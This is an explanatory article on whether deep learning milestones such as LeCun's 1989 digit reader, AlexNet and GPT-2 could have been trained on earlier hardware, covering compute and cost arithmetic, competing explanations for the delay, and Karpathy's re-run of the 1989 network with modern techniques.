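# Could Deep Learning Breakthroughs Have Run on Earlier Hardware?

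## What it means to say a result was possible earlier

Deep learning builds software from examples rather than hand-written rules. To make a program that tells cats from dogs, a programmer sets up a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and a computer tunes those numbers until the function gives the right answers on a collection of labeled photographs. Chatbots, image generators and speech recognizers are all built this way. The basic techniques date from the 1980s, but deep learning came to dominate AI research only after 2012. Several researchers have tried to work out whether its best-known results could have been achieved years earlier on the computers available then, and they disagree about what their findings imply about the delay.

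### Networks, training and three landmarks

The adjustable function is a neural network, which consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes many weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum and passes the results to the next layer. The weights are the network's parameters. Without the nonlinear function, a stack of layers could compute nothing more than a single set of weighted sums.

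Training usually relies on an algorithm called backpropagation. The computer runs an example forward through the layers and compares the output with the correct answer. It then works backward from the last layer, using the chain rule of calculus to find how a small change in each parameter would change the error, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. Training repeats this loop thousands or millions of times. *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), published by the Computer History Museum, traces the early history. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built networks with one layer of adjustable weights. Nobody had a good way to train more than one layer, and by the early 1970s AI researchers had largely given up on the idea. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams revived it in 1986 with two papers showing that backpropagation could train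 several layers together.

Most of the later successes with images used a convolutional network, in which a whole group of units shares one small set of weights and each unit takes its input from a different patch of the picture. This lets the network detect the same pattern anywhere in the picture with far fewer parameters than if every unit were connected to every pixel. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes a network in which groups of 576 units share 26 weights, so that 98,442 connections need only 2,578 parameters. That network descends from the oldest landmark in the debate, the handwritten zip code reader described in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989).

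The next landmark is AlexNet, a convolutional network with 60 million parameters that won the 2012 ImageNet contest for sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton) reports that the network's five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of the test pictures, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

GPT-2 handles text and uses a different design, the transformer. Each layer of a transformer gives every word (or fragment of a word) a weighted mixture of information from other words, an operation called attention, and the network computes the weights afresh for each passage. Earlier language networks worked through a sentence one word at a time, but a transformer can process all the positions in a passage at once during training, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. OpenAI's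 *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2 as a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters, trained only to predict the next word of text from the internet.

### The arithmetic of a training run

Claims that one of these systems could have come earlier usually start by dividing a network's training compute by a machine's speed. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train the network once, and speed is the number of FLOP the machine performs each second (FLOP/s). Our World in Data (2025) defines a FLOP as one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of floating-point numbers, the computer's format for numbers with a fractional part.

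*Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives a rule for counting that total. The forward pass takes about two FLOP per connection and the backward pass about four, so each example takes about six FLOP per connection. For the 98,442-connection digit reader, that is about 590,000 FLOP per example. Le Cun and colleagues trained it with 30 passes through 9,840 digits, for a total of about 1.7 × 10^11 FLOP. The job took about three days on a Sun workstation, so the workstation averaged about 670,000 FLOP/s. This is rough, since their version of backpropagation did some extra work and the three days included testing.

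Going the other way, from compute to time, the formula is:

training time = training compute / (machine speed × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a machine's rated speed that it reaches in a real run. Suppose a network needs 10^15 FLOP and the machine is rated at 10^9 FLOP/s. At full speed the run takes 10^6 seconds, or 11.6 days. At 25% utilization it takes four times as long, about 46 days.

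No real training run reaches the hardware's full speed. Epoch AI suggests assuming 30% of full speed for large language models and 40% for other networks, and it measured between 30% and 75% for convolutional networks on single graphics chips. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a dataset of more than 120 historical systems, often assumes 10%, which would stretch the hypothetical run to 116 days. A careless choice of utilization alone can therefore change an answer by a factor of three or more.

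Dividing the number of operations in a training run by a chip's rated speed can underestimate the training time. For the 1989 digit reader and one of the two graphics cards used to train AlexNet, rated at about 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP/s, this method gives a tenth of a second, but training would take longer. When the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt this network in 2022, it trained more slowly on an A100, a far faster data-center chip, than on his laptop's processor. He attributed this to the network's small size and to training on one example at a time, which leaves most of a chip built for thousands of simultaneous calculations unused.

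A large network's parameters and intermediate results have to fit in memory. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that memory and the training time they were willing to tolerate were the main limits on AlexNet's size. Each of their GPUs had 3 gigabytes of memory, so they split the network across two. Even when everything fits, the processor may spend much of its time waiting for data, because memory speeds have improved more slowly than processor speeds.

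Splitting the work also adds communication time, since the chips must exchange intermediate results. The AlexNet team let its two cards communicate only at certain layers, to keep the traffic to an acceptable fraction of the computation. Communication between machines is slower still. For the same card, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Distributed Training Interactive Simulator* assumes 8 gigabytes per second between cards in one machine and 1 gigabyte per second between machines. A thousand slow processors therefore do not match one processor a thousand times as fast. LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, recalls that the speed of a 54-neuron chip from Bell Laboratories in the 1980s depended on how quickly data could get on and off it, and concludes that the performance of the whole system matters much more than raw speed.

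Numerical precision also affects whether a result was possible earlier. Computers store numbers in 16, 32 or 64 bits, and a machine has a different rated speed for each. The GPU model used to train AlexNet was rated at 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers and an eighth of that with 64-bit ones, so dividing a training run's operation count by the wrong rating gives a time that is off by a factor of eight. Training in fewer bits is faster, but only on hardware that supports the format, and if an experiment fails, the researcher may not know whether the idea or the rounding was at fault.

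### Runnable, affordable, findable

If the division is done properly and gives 46 days, then a machine of the time could have run the computation, so the result was runnable. It might still not have been affordable, because someone might have been unable to pay for the machine or get permission to use it. Whether anyone could have found the method from what people knew then is a third question.

Even "runnable" depends on how long a wait somebody would accept, because a general-purpose computer with enough storage will eventually finish any training run. ENIAC, the US Army's computer of 1946, did about 500 FLOP/s and would need some 63,000 years for 10^15 FLOP.

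A training run can be technically possible on old hardware but too expensive. Epoch AI calculated with its simulator that the graphics cards of 2012 could have completed a run of 10^26 FLOP, about the size of GPT-4's, in three months. The run would have needed 16 million cards costing around $5 billion, whereas the chips in the cluster that trained GPT-4 cost around $400 million. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* prices a run of the same size on Titan, the largest supercomputer of 2012, at $12 billion in today's money. The two figures differ partly because the MIT estimate includes electricity and assumes that Titan reaches only a quarter of its peak speed. At that speed one Titan would need about 470 years, so the $12 billion covers many Titans. A government or a very large company could have paid for the run in 2012, but a university laboratory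 could not. On ENIAC it would cost about 9 × 10^21 dollars, some 70 million times the world's present annual output.

A researcher can have the money and the machine to produce a result and still lack the method. Suppose that in 1995 a weather office owns the 10^9 FLOP/s computer of the earlier example and lends it to a medical researcher for free. A certain network can learn to spot tumors in X-rays with 10^15 FLOP of training, which takes 46 days at 25% utilization. The result is therefore runnable and affordable. But the training stalls unless the parameters start out within a narrow range of values, and nobody will work out that range until 2010. The researcher does not know that the starting values are the problem, or that any network can do the job. Even if she guesses correctly that the starting values matter, trying 200 settings at 46 days each would take 25 years. More likely, she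 stops after three failures and reasonably concludes that neural networks cannot read X-rays.

Real researchers search more cleverly than this, testing ideas in short, small runs first, so a method can be more or less findable. Findability also depends on the hardware. On a machine a hundred times as fast, the same blind search would take three months. LeCun goes further, writing that hardware and software tools limit the ideas researchers "will allow themselves to pursue". If so, a slow machine may keep a method from being tried at all.

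The final run was only part of the work behind the real landmarks, too. AlexNet's final run took five to six days, but Hsu reports that Alex Krizhevsky had spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network on a computer in his bedroom. Published figures for training compute leave that year out. Epoch AI counts only the final run, because researchers seldom report how much computing they did before it.

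### Re-runs, feasibility estimates and efficiency measurements

The evidence on whether results could have come earlier is of three kinds, and they differ in what they hold fixed.

A re-run applies later methods to an old task. Karpathy added later techniques to the 1989 digit reader but kept the number of training images and the computation needed to run the finished network the same. Because a re-run trains an actual network, a good one is solid evidence that the techniques work at the old scale. It is poor evidence about whether researchers could have found them at the time, because the person doing the re-run already knows which techniques succeeded and can test each attempt quickly. Karpathy's laptop repeated in 90 seconds a training run that took a workstation three days in 1989.

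A feasibility estimate takes a known result and its recipe as given and involves no training. The estimator looks up the training compute and divides it by the speed of an older machine. The blogger Dynomight did this for GPT-2 and BlueGene/L, the fastest supercomputer of 2005, and got about 41 days at the machine's full rated speed. The accuracy of such an estimate depends on its figures for compute and utilization. It helps answer whether the older machine could have run the training, and sometimes whether anyone could have afforded it. Dynomight acknowledges the other obstacles, which were that transformers did not exist in 2005 and that the laboratory that owned BlueGene/L had nuclear weapons as its priority.

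Researchers can measure algorithmic efficiency by fixing a level of performance and tracking how much compute it takes to reach it as methods improve. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) chose the accuracy of AlexNet, which included the correct label among its five guesses for 79.1% of images when they retrained it. They then trained later image networks and counted the compute each used to match that accuracy. By 2019 the best needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, a halving every 16 months. It made 22 times fewer passes through the data, and each pass used half as much compute. They estimated that hardware improving at the original Moore's law rate would have given a factor of 11 over the same period.

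A 44-fold gain suggests that someone who had the 2019 method in 2012 could have matched AlexNet on a machine 44 times slower. But the size of the gain depends on how long AlexNet was trained. It had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and Hernandez and Brown note that the gain would have been 30-fold if training had stopped there.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures progress both as less compute for the same capability and as more capability for the same compute. Such gains are usually plotted against time, a practice that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) questions. The compute budgets of notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so later methods were nearly always tested in bigger runs, and much of the measured gain may come from the size of the runs rather than from newer ideas. This matters for earlier hardware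 because a technique that helps only in large runs would have done little for anyone limited to small ones.

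## Four explanations of why deep learning took so long

Twenty-six years passed between the backpropagation papers of 1986 and AlexNet, and another seven before GPT-2. Writers who have tried to explain these gaps disagree about what researchers lacked. Some say ideas, and some say fast enough hardware. Others think the hardware could have handled the successful run, but not the many failures that had to come first. Still others point to data, money and the confidence to spend it. Most writers combine these explanations, and AlexNet has been cited as evidence for all of them.

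### Missing ideas

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, holds the boldest version of the ideas view. Starting in 2008, he debated the economist Robin Hanson about whether an AI might improve its own design so quickly that it surpassed human ability within weeks or hours. The answer depended partly on whether ideas or hardware limited AI progress. If ideas were the limit, a program could improve itself on one computer, but if hardware was the limit, it would have to buy or build more machines.

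Yudkowsky thought ideas mattered far more. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, he guessed that a 2008 desktop computer, or perhaps even a 1996 one, could run a mind about as smart as a person's if somebody knew how to write the program. He also expected about ten deep insights, possibly only one or two, to take AI from below human level to above it. Hanson thought powerful insights were rare and that any useful tool needed thousands of small ones. He thought AI succeeds "when hardware costs fall enough to implement old methods more vigorously".

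Hanson is right on this point, according to the post. The compute used for machine-learning runs doubled every six months between 2012 and 2020, and most of the gains in performance depended on that growth. The post's example is AlexNet, whose team wrote its code in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming graphics chips, which let them train a far bigger network in about a week.

A reader replied with a thought experiment in which someone can send one of two shipments back to 2008. One is a load of H100s, the Nvidia chips used to train large language models in 2023, with everything needed to run them. Each chip is rated at about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. The other is "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, along with some other machine-learning papers from the following years. The reader would send the papers. With the chips, people in 2008 might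 have invented transformers eventually, but they had little use for extra compute until somebody found a method that could use it. With the papers, they would have got a long way on the machines they had and known what sort of faster machine to build.

The post's writer answered that AlexNet used convolutions, backpropagation and the rectified linear unit (a simple nonlinear function), and that its team invented none of them. The writer asked what important result had come without a great deal of compute, but conceded that they would prefer to receive the transformer paper in that imaginary 2008.

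The reader then argued more specifically that engineers in 2008 could have had GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, working within a year if they had been given the recipe. They could have wired together existing graphics chips or ordered special ones from a factory. The reader thought that with today's chips but no recipe, the same engineers would still have needed many years to reach GPT-3, because thinking up experiments, coding them and interpreting the results takes longer than waiting for the computer to run them.

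GPT-J has four times as many parameters as GPT-2, so the reader set a harder target than the argument has to meet. The point about waiting is weaker, because a year is only long enough for about sixty runs the length of AlexNet's final one. Short trial runs allow more experiments, but a researcher with one machine still spends a lot of time waiting to learn whether a change helped.

A bigger difficulty is that the papers, like the chips, come from the future. The transformer paper and its companions record what worked in a great many experiments run on the hardware of the 2010s, so sending them to 2008 also sends the results of later computing. The thought experiment makes a good case that a working recipe is more useful than a large supply of chips, but it doesn't explain how anyone in 2008 could have found the recipe. One clever idea would not have been enough. Dynomight's list of things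 that nobody knew about in 2005 includes the transformer, the Adam optimizer (a rule for adjusting the parameters during training), layer normalization, schedules for changing the step size and modern tokenizers, which cut text into fragments.

Yudkowsky attributes the decade of growing compute to "cognitive limitations of the researchers rather than a basic fact about computer science". He is defending a claim about which results were runnable on old machines. The claim may be right. The compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold by 2019, which is some evidence that early methods wasted a lot of it. But researchers made those savings after 2012, with faster machines to experiment on, so the fall doesn't show which results were findable with slower ones.

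### Slow hardware

Zach Brown and Alex Fogelson, who wrote MIT FutureTech's analysis of what it would have cost to train a modern model in 1946, think the ideas came before the machines needed to carry them out. In 1948 Claude Shannon showed that statistics could predict the next piece of an English text from the words before it. In the same paper he introduced entropy as a way to score such predictions, and today's measures derive from it. Rosenblatt was discussing networks deeper than his own by 1962, and several people developed early forms of backpropagation before the 1980s. Text prediction and neural networks were combined only around 1990, when Jeffrey Elman proposed a network that read a sentence word by word and guessed the next word.

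Brown and Fogelson argue further that more compute would have led researchers to the missing ideas. Impressive results would have shown which directions were worth pursuing, drawn new people into the field and attracted money. They quote two neural network researchers, Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr, who wrote in a 1990 review of the field's previous thirty years that researchers mostly simulated their networks on ordinary serial computers, and that "speed limitations keep such networks relatively small". This is good evidence that hardware limited the size of networks, but Widrow and Lehr could not know what larger ones would have done.

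Brown and Fogelson's price estimates for a run of 10^26 FLOP show how far hardware had to come. By their figures, ENIAC cost $487,000 to build and drew 150 kilowatts. Electricity for its nine years of service, at 2 cents a kilowatt-hour, adds about $237,000, for a total of $724,000, or $12.2 million in 2026 money. Running without a break at 500 FLOP/s, it would have done 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP in that time. A run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore take about 7 × 10^14 ENIAC lifetimes and cost $8.6 × 10^21, which Brown and Fogelson round to $9 billion trillion.

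For Titan, Brown and Fogelson start from $97 million for construction and an upgrade. Seven years of electricity at 8,200 kilowatts and 6 cents a kilowatt-hour adds $30 million. At a quarter of its peak speed, Titan would perform about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, so the run needs 67 Titans for seven years each. That would cost $8.5 billion in the dollars of the time, or $12 billion after inflation of about 40%. The 25% utilization is uncertain, since they took it from the output of two AI models, which described it as historically reasonable. At the 10% that Epoch AI often assumes, the cost would be $30 billion.

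The prices are sound, but a comparison based on them is wrong. Brown and Fogelson say that cost fell 719 trillion-fold from ENIAC to Titan, but the fall calculated from their own totals is 719 billion-fold. The error carries over into their claim that hardware efficiency grew almost 2,000 times as much as investment in compute between 1946 and 2012. They assume that investment rose 1.5-fold a year, or about 4 × 10^11-fold over 66 years, so the corrected ratio is about 1.7.

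This may weaken the hardware view less than it seems to. Brown and Fogelson have "investment" growing 4.3-fold a year since 2012, close to the 4.1-fold a year that other researchers report for the compute budgets of notable models. If their "investment" is actually the compute used in each run, it already includes the gains from cheaper machines. In that case, cheaper machines account for the whole rise before 2012, and the money spent on each run hardly changed.

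Much depends on which system the hardware was too slow for. A run of 10^26 FLOP is about the size of a recent frontier model. GPT-2 took something like 10^21 FLOP, by Dynomight's estimate, which is 100,000 times less, and the digit reader of 1989 took about 1.7 × 10^11. Applying the same cost per operation to all three gives these prices in today's dollars:

| Machine | Frontier model (10^26 FLOP) | GPT-2 (10^21 FLOP) | 1989 digit reader (1.7 × 10^11 FLOP) |
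|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC, 1946 | 9 × 10^21 | 9 × 10^16 | 15 million |
| Titan, 2012 | 12 billion | 120,000 | under one cent |
| Rented H100 chips, 2026 | 105 million | about 1,000 | under one cent |

ENIAC would have needed almost eleven years to train the digit reader, longer than its working life, and its memory could not have held the network anyway. Training GPT-2 on ENIAC would have cost about 700 times the world's annual output. Titan, running at a quarter of its peak speed, could train GPT-2 in less than two days, and an ordinary research grant could cover the price if the laboratory sold time on the machine. Yet GPT-2 appeared seven years after Titan. The cost of the final run therefore largely explains why nobody had a language model in 1946, but it explains little of the wait after 2012.

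Karpathy defends a broader version of the hardware view. After his experiment with the 1989 digit reader, he wrote that computing infrastructure and software had limited progress in deep learning for decades. Because AlexNet's design and training method would have looked very familiar to LeCun in 1989, Karpathy gives most of the credit for the 2012 result to the thousands of engineers who made chips faster, hard drives bigger and graphics cards programmable. He also credits the people behind Google Image Search, which supplied candidate pictures for ImageNet, and Amazon Mechanical Turk, where paid workers cleaned up the labels. He calls the work of Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton the "final assembly".

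Karpathy asked himself what could have brought AlexNet forward ten years and could not name a single thing. A reader offered a parallel from the steam engine. James Watt had a better design but could not get it to work reliably, because steam leaked between the piston and the cylinder. The engine worked once John Wilkinson applied a technique he had developed for boring cannon. Karpathy sees the convolutional network the same way, as a complete idea that needed tools that other people had not yet developed.

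The available tools also influence which ideas people keep. LeCun's remark about the ideas researchers will allow themselves to pursue describes one form of this, and the "hardware lottery" is another. An idea wins the lottery when it happens to suit the chips and software of its day, and it may beat a better idea that doesn't. Convolutional networks need many multiplications that a chip can do in parallel, and manufacturers had built graphics cards to do that for video games. Suiting the hardware matters even more now that companies design specialized chips for neural networks, because an idea that doesn't fit those chips misses out on a large gain in speed.

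If the hardware lottery matters, total FLOP/s is an incomplete measure of whether earlier hardware could have supported deep learning. Two machines with the same rated speed may favor different methods, and a researcher in 1995 with plenty of serial computing might have had good reason to work on something other than neural networks.

### The cost of searching

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen partly agrees with both sides in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, a draft for his 2019 newsletter. He thinks that people with the right techniques could have built impressive prototypes on existing supercomputers years earlier, and that those prototypes would have justified more spending. But he sees a Catch-22, because researchers could find the right techniques only by running many failed prototypes on the same supercomputers, and nobody would pay for the failures without first seeing a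 success. In his account, the field had to wait until computing was so cheap that someone with almost no funding could work through the failures, and then the results came in quick succession. Branwen writes that if researchers had known what they were doing from the start, there would have been a gradual rise from the 1980s on.

At Dynomight's estimate of 41 days to train GPT-2, BlueGene/L could have completed about nine full runs in a year if it did no nuclear weapons work. A team that needed thirty failed runs before its first success would have occupied the $290 million machine for more than three years before getting a working model. Krizhevsky, working at home with two gaming cards, could fail for a year without anyone objecting.

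Branwen's second trap concerns rival methods. When computers are weak and data scarce, researchers get better results by writing human knowledge into a program than by having a general method learn everything. Suppose that in 1995 a program of hand-written rules misreads 10% of addresses and a neural network using the same compute misreads 20%. With a thousand times the compute, the rules would misread 8% and the network 1%. Nobody in 1995 can make the second comparison, and the first justifies cutting the network's funding. The network's poor record then makes any forecast that cheap computing will make it succeed sound like wishful thinking.

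From this he concludes that there is no alternate history in which neural networks triumph in the 1970s. He thinks it would have made little difference if someone had introduced convolutions in that decade or backpropagation in the 1950s. His favorite evidence is the residual network. Each group of layers in it adds its result to its input instead of replacing it, which makes very deep networks trainable. Residual networks transformed the field in 2015, but in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, a 2024 conversation, he says that researchers had published the idea in 1988. He says it worked then, but at a scale too small to be useful, so people forgot it.

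In the interview, Branwen also says that so many runs fail because the result can depend heavily on small choices of design and of hyperparameters, the settings such as step size that a researcher fixes before training. Someone who has compute for only a few attempts usually gives up, whereas someone with more keeps trying until one works, and can then simplify it and find out why it works. Branwen gives the example of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games. DeepMind's researchers trained many versions with different settings and noticed that they could remove more and more of the program's search through possible moves and get a better player.

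In the 2000s he knew the argument, made by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, that the right algorithms would follow once there was enough computing power, but he thought it was ludicrous. AlexNet made him pay attention, and GPT-3 convinced him. "We built the compute, and the algorithms did come," he wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, his 2020 essay on GPT-3. He also recalls that Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, extrapolated the price of computing and expected the first generalist system around 2019, the year GPT-2 came out.

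A forecast that used only hardware trends and was about right is weak evidence that hardware determined the pace of progress, whether the compute was needed for the final training run or for the search that led to it. The evidence is weak because people remember the forecasters who were right more than those who were wrong.

One weakness in Branwen's argument is the assumption that researchers had to search at full scale. If a good method already beats its rivals in runs that take an hour, trial and error takes little compute, and researchers can find the method without large machines. The 1988 residual network is evidence for both sides. Small machines were enough for somebody to find it and see it work, but not to show why it mattered.

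The second is that the Catch-22 holds only if every sponsor stays timid. It makes the search expensive but not impossible. A government that devoted a few years of supercomputer time to neural networks, as governments did to weapons and weather, would have escaped it. Branwen's claim that no alternate history exists therefore rests partly on a judgment about institutions. Explanations that stress money and conviction also make claims about the same institutions.

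### Data, conviction and money

Dynomight draws an analogy to the ancient Romans, who never tried to explore the Atlantic because they had no reason to think there was anything in it. If they had found a chest of gold in Carthage after destroying it in 146 BC, labeled as coming from Gold Island, somewhere in the middle of the ocean, they would plausibly have learned to build great ships and gone to look.

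The same goes for language models. Suppose that civilization collapses a few years from now and that our descendants regain 2005 technology a thousand years later. All they remember about language models is that 10^21 FLOP is enough to train a statistical model on huge amounts of text so that it can write usefully. Dynomight thinks it is debatable whether they would try this on their 2005 computers or wait for those of 2018, but that they would probably do it sooner than we did.

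They would have a reason to invest that we lacked. Dynomight compares language models with the Moon landing. In 1961 the United States knew roughly what it would take to put people on the Moon and knew that success would be magnificent, so it could plan a long and costly program. Around 2000 nobody knew how to make language models better, what that would cost, how long it would take or how good the models would be. Progress came in small steps, each of which had to look worthwhile on its own. Cheaper computing sped this up because it produced results that attracted people and money, which led to more results.

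The mathematician Norbert Wiener had made a similar point about nuclear weapons in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He thought the one secret about the atomic bomb worth keeping was that it could be built, because a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is already halfway to finding it. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three creators, applies this to neural networks. *The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes him as saying that the ideas were all there, but data, compute and "conviction" were missing.

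The best support for the conviction view comes from a late example, GPT-3. *The Scaling Hypothesis* puts its training compute at 3,640 petaflop/s-days, about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is only twice OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind presented in 2017. The essay estimates that GPT-3 cost roughly $5 million, which is a lot for a machine-learning project but trivial for a government. Branwen thinks Google Brain and DeepMind had the hardware, budgets and people to build it first, but did not believe that simply making a network bigger would work so well. The chips of 2017 would not have prevented a company that used that much compute on Go from using it on text.

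The same essay gives a reason to doubt that an impressive demonstration always persuades people. Months after OpenAI had announced GPT-3, Branwen could not name a rival model of the same kind that was even a tenth as large. In the interview he recalls that people on Twitter took the results as proof that scaling worked badly. An arms race did follow, but some of the best-informed people in the field had been unimpressed by the results. Our descendants of 2005, with a single remembered sentence and no demonstration, might well dismiss the idea too.

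AI always had believers, but they also had to back the right project. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat concluded that AI learned slowly because it knew too little, so he set out to enter the missing knowledge by hand in a system called Cyc. Its owners say it now contains 25 million facts and rules. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* records that Hanson thought the approach promising during the debate, while Yudkowsky gave it almost no chance. Language models overtook Cyc long ago. But someone in 1990 who wanted to back an ambitious AI project for decades could have found it at least as convincing as a neural network that read digits. Dynomight's remembered sentence matters so much because it identifies which approach to pursue.

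Another explanation is that data was scarce. In a 2016 essay excerpted by beSpacific, Alexander Wissner-Gross looked at the timing of the most publicized AI advances of the previous thirty years and concluded that many had probably been delayed by a lack of data. He suggested that datasets, more than algorithms, might be the main limit on human-level AI.

AlexNet shows both the appeal of this method and its flaw. LeCun's group described its convolutional network in 1989, 23 years before AlexNet, while the ImageNet photographs became available in 2009, only three years before. The short gap makes data look like the missing ingredient, but Nvidia released CUDA in 2007, and that five-year gap makes almost as good a case for programmable graphics cards. The last ingredient to arrive will always have the shortest gap, and here several arrived at about the same time.

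A list of famous advances also leaves out the datasets that didn't lead to a breakthrough, so we can't use it to estimate how often a new dataset is enough. And sometimes the plan for a model may lead to the dataset. OpenAI collected GPT-2's training text in order to train GPT-2, so the gap between dataset and breakthrough was close to zero.

Data also depended on hardware. Brown and Fogelson point out that a collection of text the size of the internet needs an internet, with many people writing on cheap computers. Scanned books do not avoid the problem, because converting them to text requires good character recognition, which is a product of AI and improves with training compute. But people still have to write the text and label the pictures, which takes years even when the hardware is ready. A reader of Dynomight's post doubted that anyone in 2005 could have gathered enough text for GPT-2,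 which was trained on about 40 gigabytes from more than 8 million documents. If the reader is right, our descendants with their remembered sentence would have had to wait for people to write enough text.

### Where the explanations part company

Nearly everyone accepts that the basic algorithms were old by 2012 and that more compute helped. The four explanations differ on four questions, and evidence can be collected on each.

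Karpathy's reworking of the 1989 digit reader helps show how much an old network gains from new methods. If techniques from later decades cut its errors sharply with the same data and a similar amount of computing, then researchers were missing ideas that their own machines could have used. If most of the improvement needs more data or a bigger network, the case that missing ideas caused the delay is weaker.

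The Titan prices suggest that GPT-2's training run would have fit on a machine available by 2012, at least on paper, and Dynomight's calculation moves that date back to 2005. The earlier a run would have fit, the less slow hardware can explain the delay, although memory, communication and the price of the machine could each make the estimate wrong.

Branwen's trap depends on whether the later methods outperform their rivals at small scale. If a transformer beats its rivals in a run that a 1995 workstation could finish overnight, then a curious graduate student could have seen its promise, and people didn't look for it because they lacked ideas or nerve. If it pulls ahead only after an enormous amount of training, then people at the time had sound reasons to prefer something else.

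Even if a training run would have fit on earlier hardware, and its method works at small scale, someone still had to find that method without already knowing the answer. Whether anyone could have done so depends on how many attempts the search took, how much computing each one needed, and how much of the work could be done with pencil and paper, where the computer's speed makes no difference.

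## Re-running LeCun's 1989 digit network with modern methods

In an experiment published in March 2022, Karpathy tested the missing-ideas view directly. He copied the 1989 zip code reader as closely as he could, then added techniques from the next 33 years in stages and counted the errors at each stage.

### The network and its copy

LeCun and colleagues trained the network on 7,291 handwritten digits, stored as 16-by-16-pixel grayscale images, and tested it on another 2,007. The network had 9,760 parameters and needed about 64,000 multiplications to classify a digit. It was the smaller predecessor of the 98,442-connection network.

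*LeCun 1989 CNN*, a web demonstration of the same network, lists its layers. The first layer slides twelve 5-by-5-pixel filters across the picture, two pixels at a time, and produces twelve 8-by-8 grids of numbers. The second layer processes those grids the same way and produces twelve 4-by-4 grids, or 192 numbers. The third layer has thirty units that each take in all 192 numbers, and it holds 5,790 of the network's 9,760 parameters. Ten output units, one for each digit, give the answer.

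Training made 23 passes through the 7,291 digits, processing 167,693 examples one at a time. At six FLOP per connection, training took about 6.4 × 10^10 FLOP. The job ran for three days on a SUN-4/260 workstation. The trained network misclassified 10 of the training digits and 102 of the test digits, a test error rate of 5%.

Karpathy wrote his copy in PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, and trained it in about 90 seconds on a MacBook Air. It misclassified 45 training digits and 82 test digits (4.09%). He couldn't match the original exactly because the 1989 paper omits some details. LeCun's team connected the first two layers "according to a scheme that will not be discussed here", so Karpathy made up a plausible one. The paper also seems to give the range of the random starting weights as 2.4 / F, where F is the number of inputs to a unit. Karpathy suspected the file had lost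 a square root sign and used 2.4 / √F. For a unit with 192 inputs, the first formula gives 0.0125 and the second 0.17, so a wrong guess could have changed early training a great deal.

Karpathy also simplified the training rule. LeCun's group had used a version of Newton's method, which estimates how sharply the error curves for each parameter and sets that parameter's step size accordingly. Karpathy used stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts every parameter after each example to reduce the error, with one shared step size. The 1989 paper had said that the Newton-based rule wasn't believed to speed up learning tremendously.

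The web demonstration's network, whose builder wrote all the mathematics by hand without a neural network library, made 84 test errors after the same 23 passes. The baseline of 82 is therefore not a quirk of Karpathy's code, although both copies used the same substitute for the original digits.

### Adding later methods

Karpathy first changed the loss, the formula that measures how wrong the network is. In 1989 each of the ten outputs went through tanh, a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to +1. Training pushed the output for the correct digit toward +1 and the other nine toward −1, and the loss was the squared distance from those targets. Because tanh is almost flat at both ends, training barely corrects an output that is near the wrong end. If the correct digit's output is −0.999, for example, the slope of the squared error with respect to the number going into tanh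 is only about 0.008 in size.

Cross-entropy loss avoids this problem. The ten raw scores z go through a formula called softmax, which turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct digit, and its slope with respect to that digit's score is p − 1. When p is 1%, the slope is −0.99, more than a hundred times as steep as in the tanh example.

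With cross-entropy, the network classified all 7,291 training digits correctly, but its test errors rose from 82 to 87. This is overfitting, in which a network fits the quirks of its training examples and does worse on new ones.

Next, Karpathy replaced gradient descent with AdamW, which keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its recent slopes (m) and one of their squares (v). It moves the parameter by an amount proportional to m / √v, so a parameter with small but consistent slopes moves about as fast as one with large slopes. AdamW also applies weight decay, shrinking every parameter slightly at each step to discourage overfitting. Test errors fell to 72, and he notes that some of the improvement may come from the weight decay.

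The network was still making no mistakes on its training digits, so Karpathy varied them with a simple form of data augmentation. Each time a digit came up, he shifted the picture by up to one pixel horizontally and vertically. This gave up to nine versions of each digit without new labeling. Because the network now had more to learn, he raised the number of passes from 23 to 60, and test errors dropped to 43. He found that extra passes without the shifts brought no substantial improvement.

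Karpathy's last change was dropout, which sets a random selection of the numbers passing through a layer to zero at each training step, so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. He dropped a quarter of the numbers entering the 30-unit layer, where most of the parameters are. Because zero is the middle of tanh's range and doesn't mean "off", he also replaced tanh with the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs zero for any negative input and leaves positive inputs unchanged. Dropout makes training noisier, so he used 80 passes, after which the network made 32 errors. Swapping tanh for ReLU in the original network had made little difference, and he credits most of this last gain to dropout.

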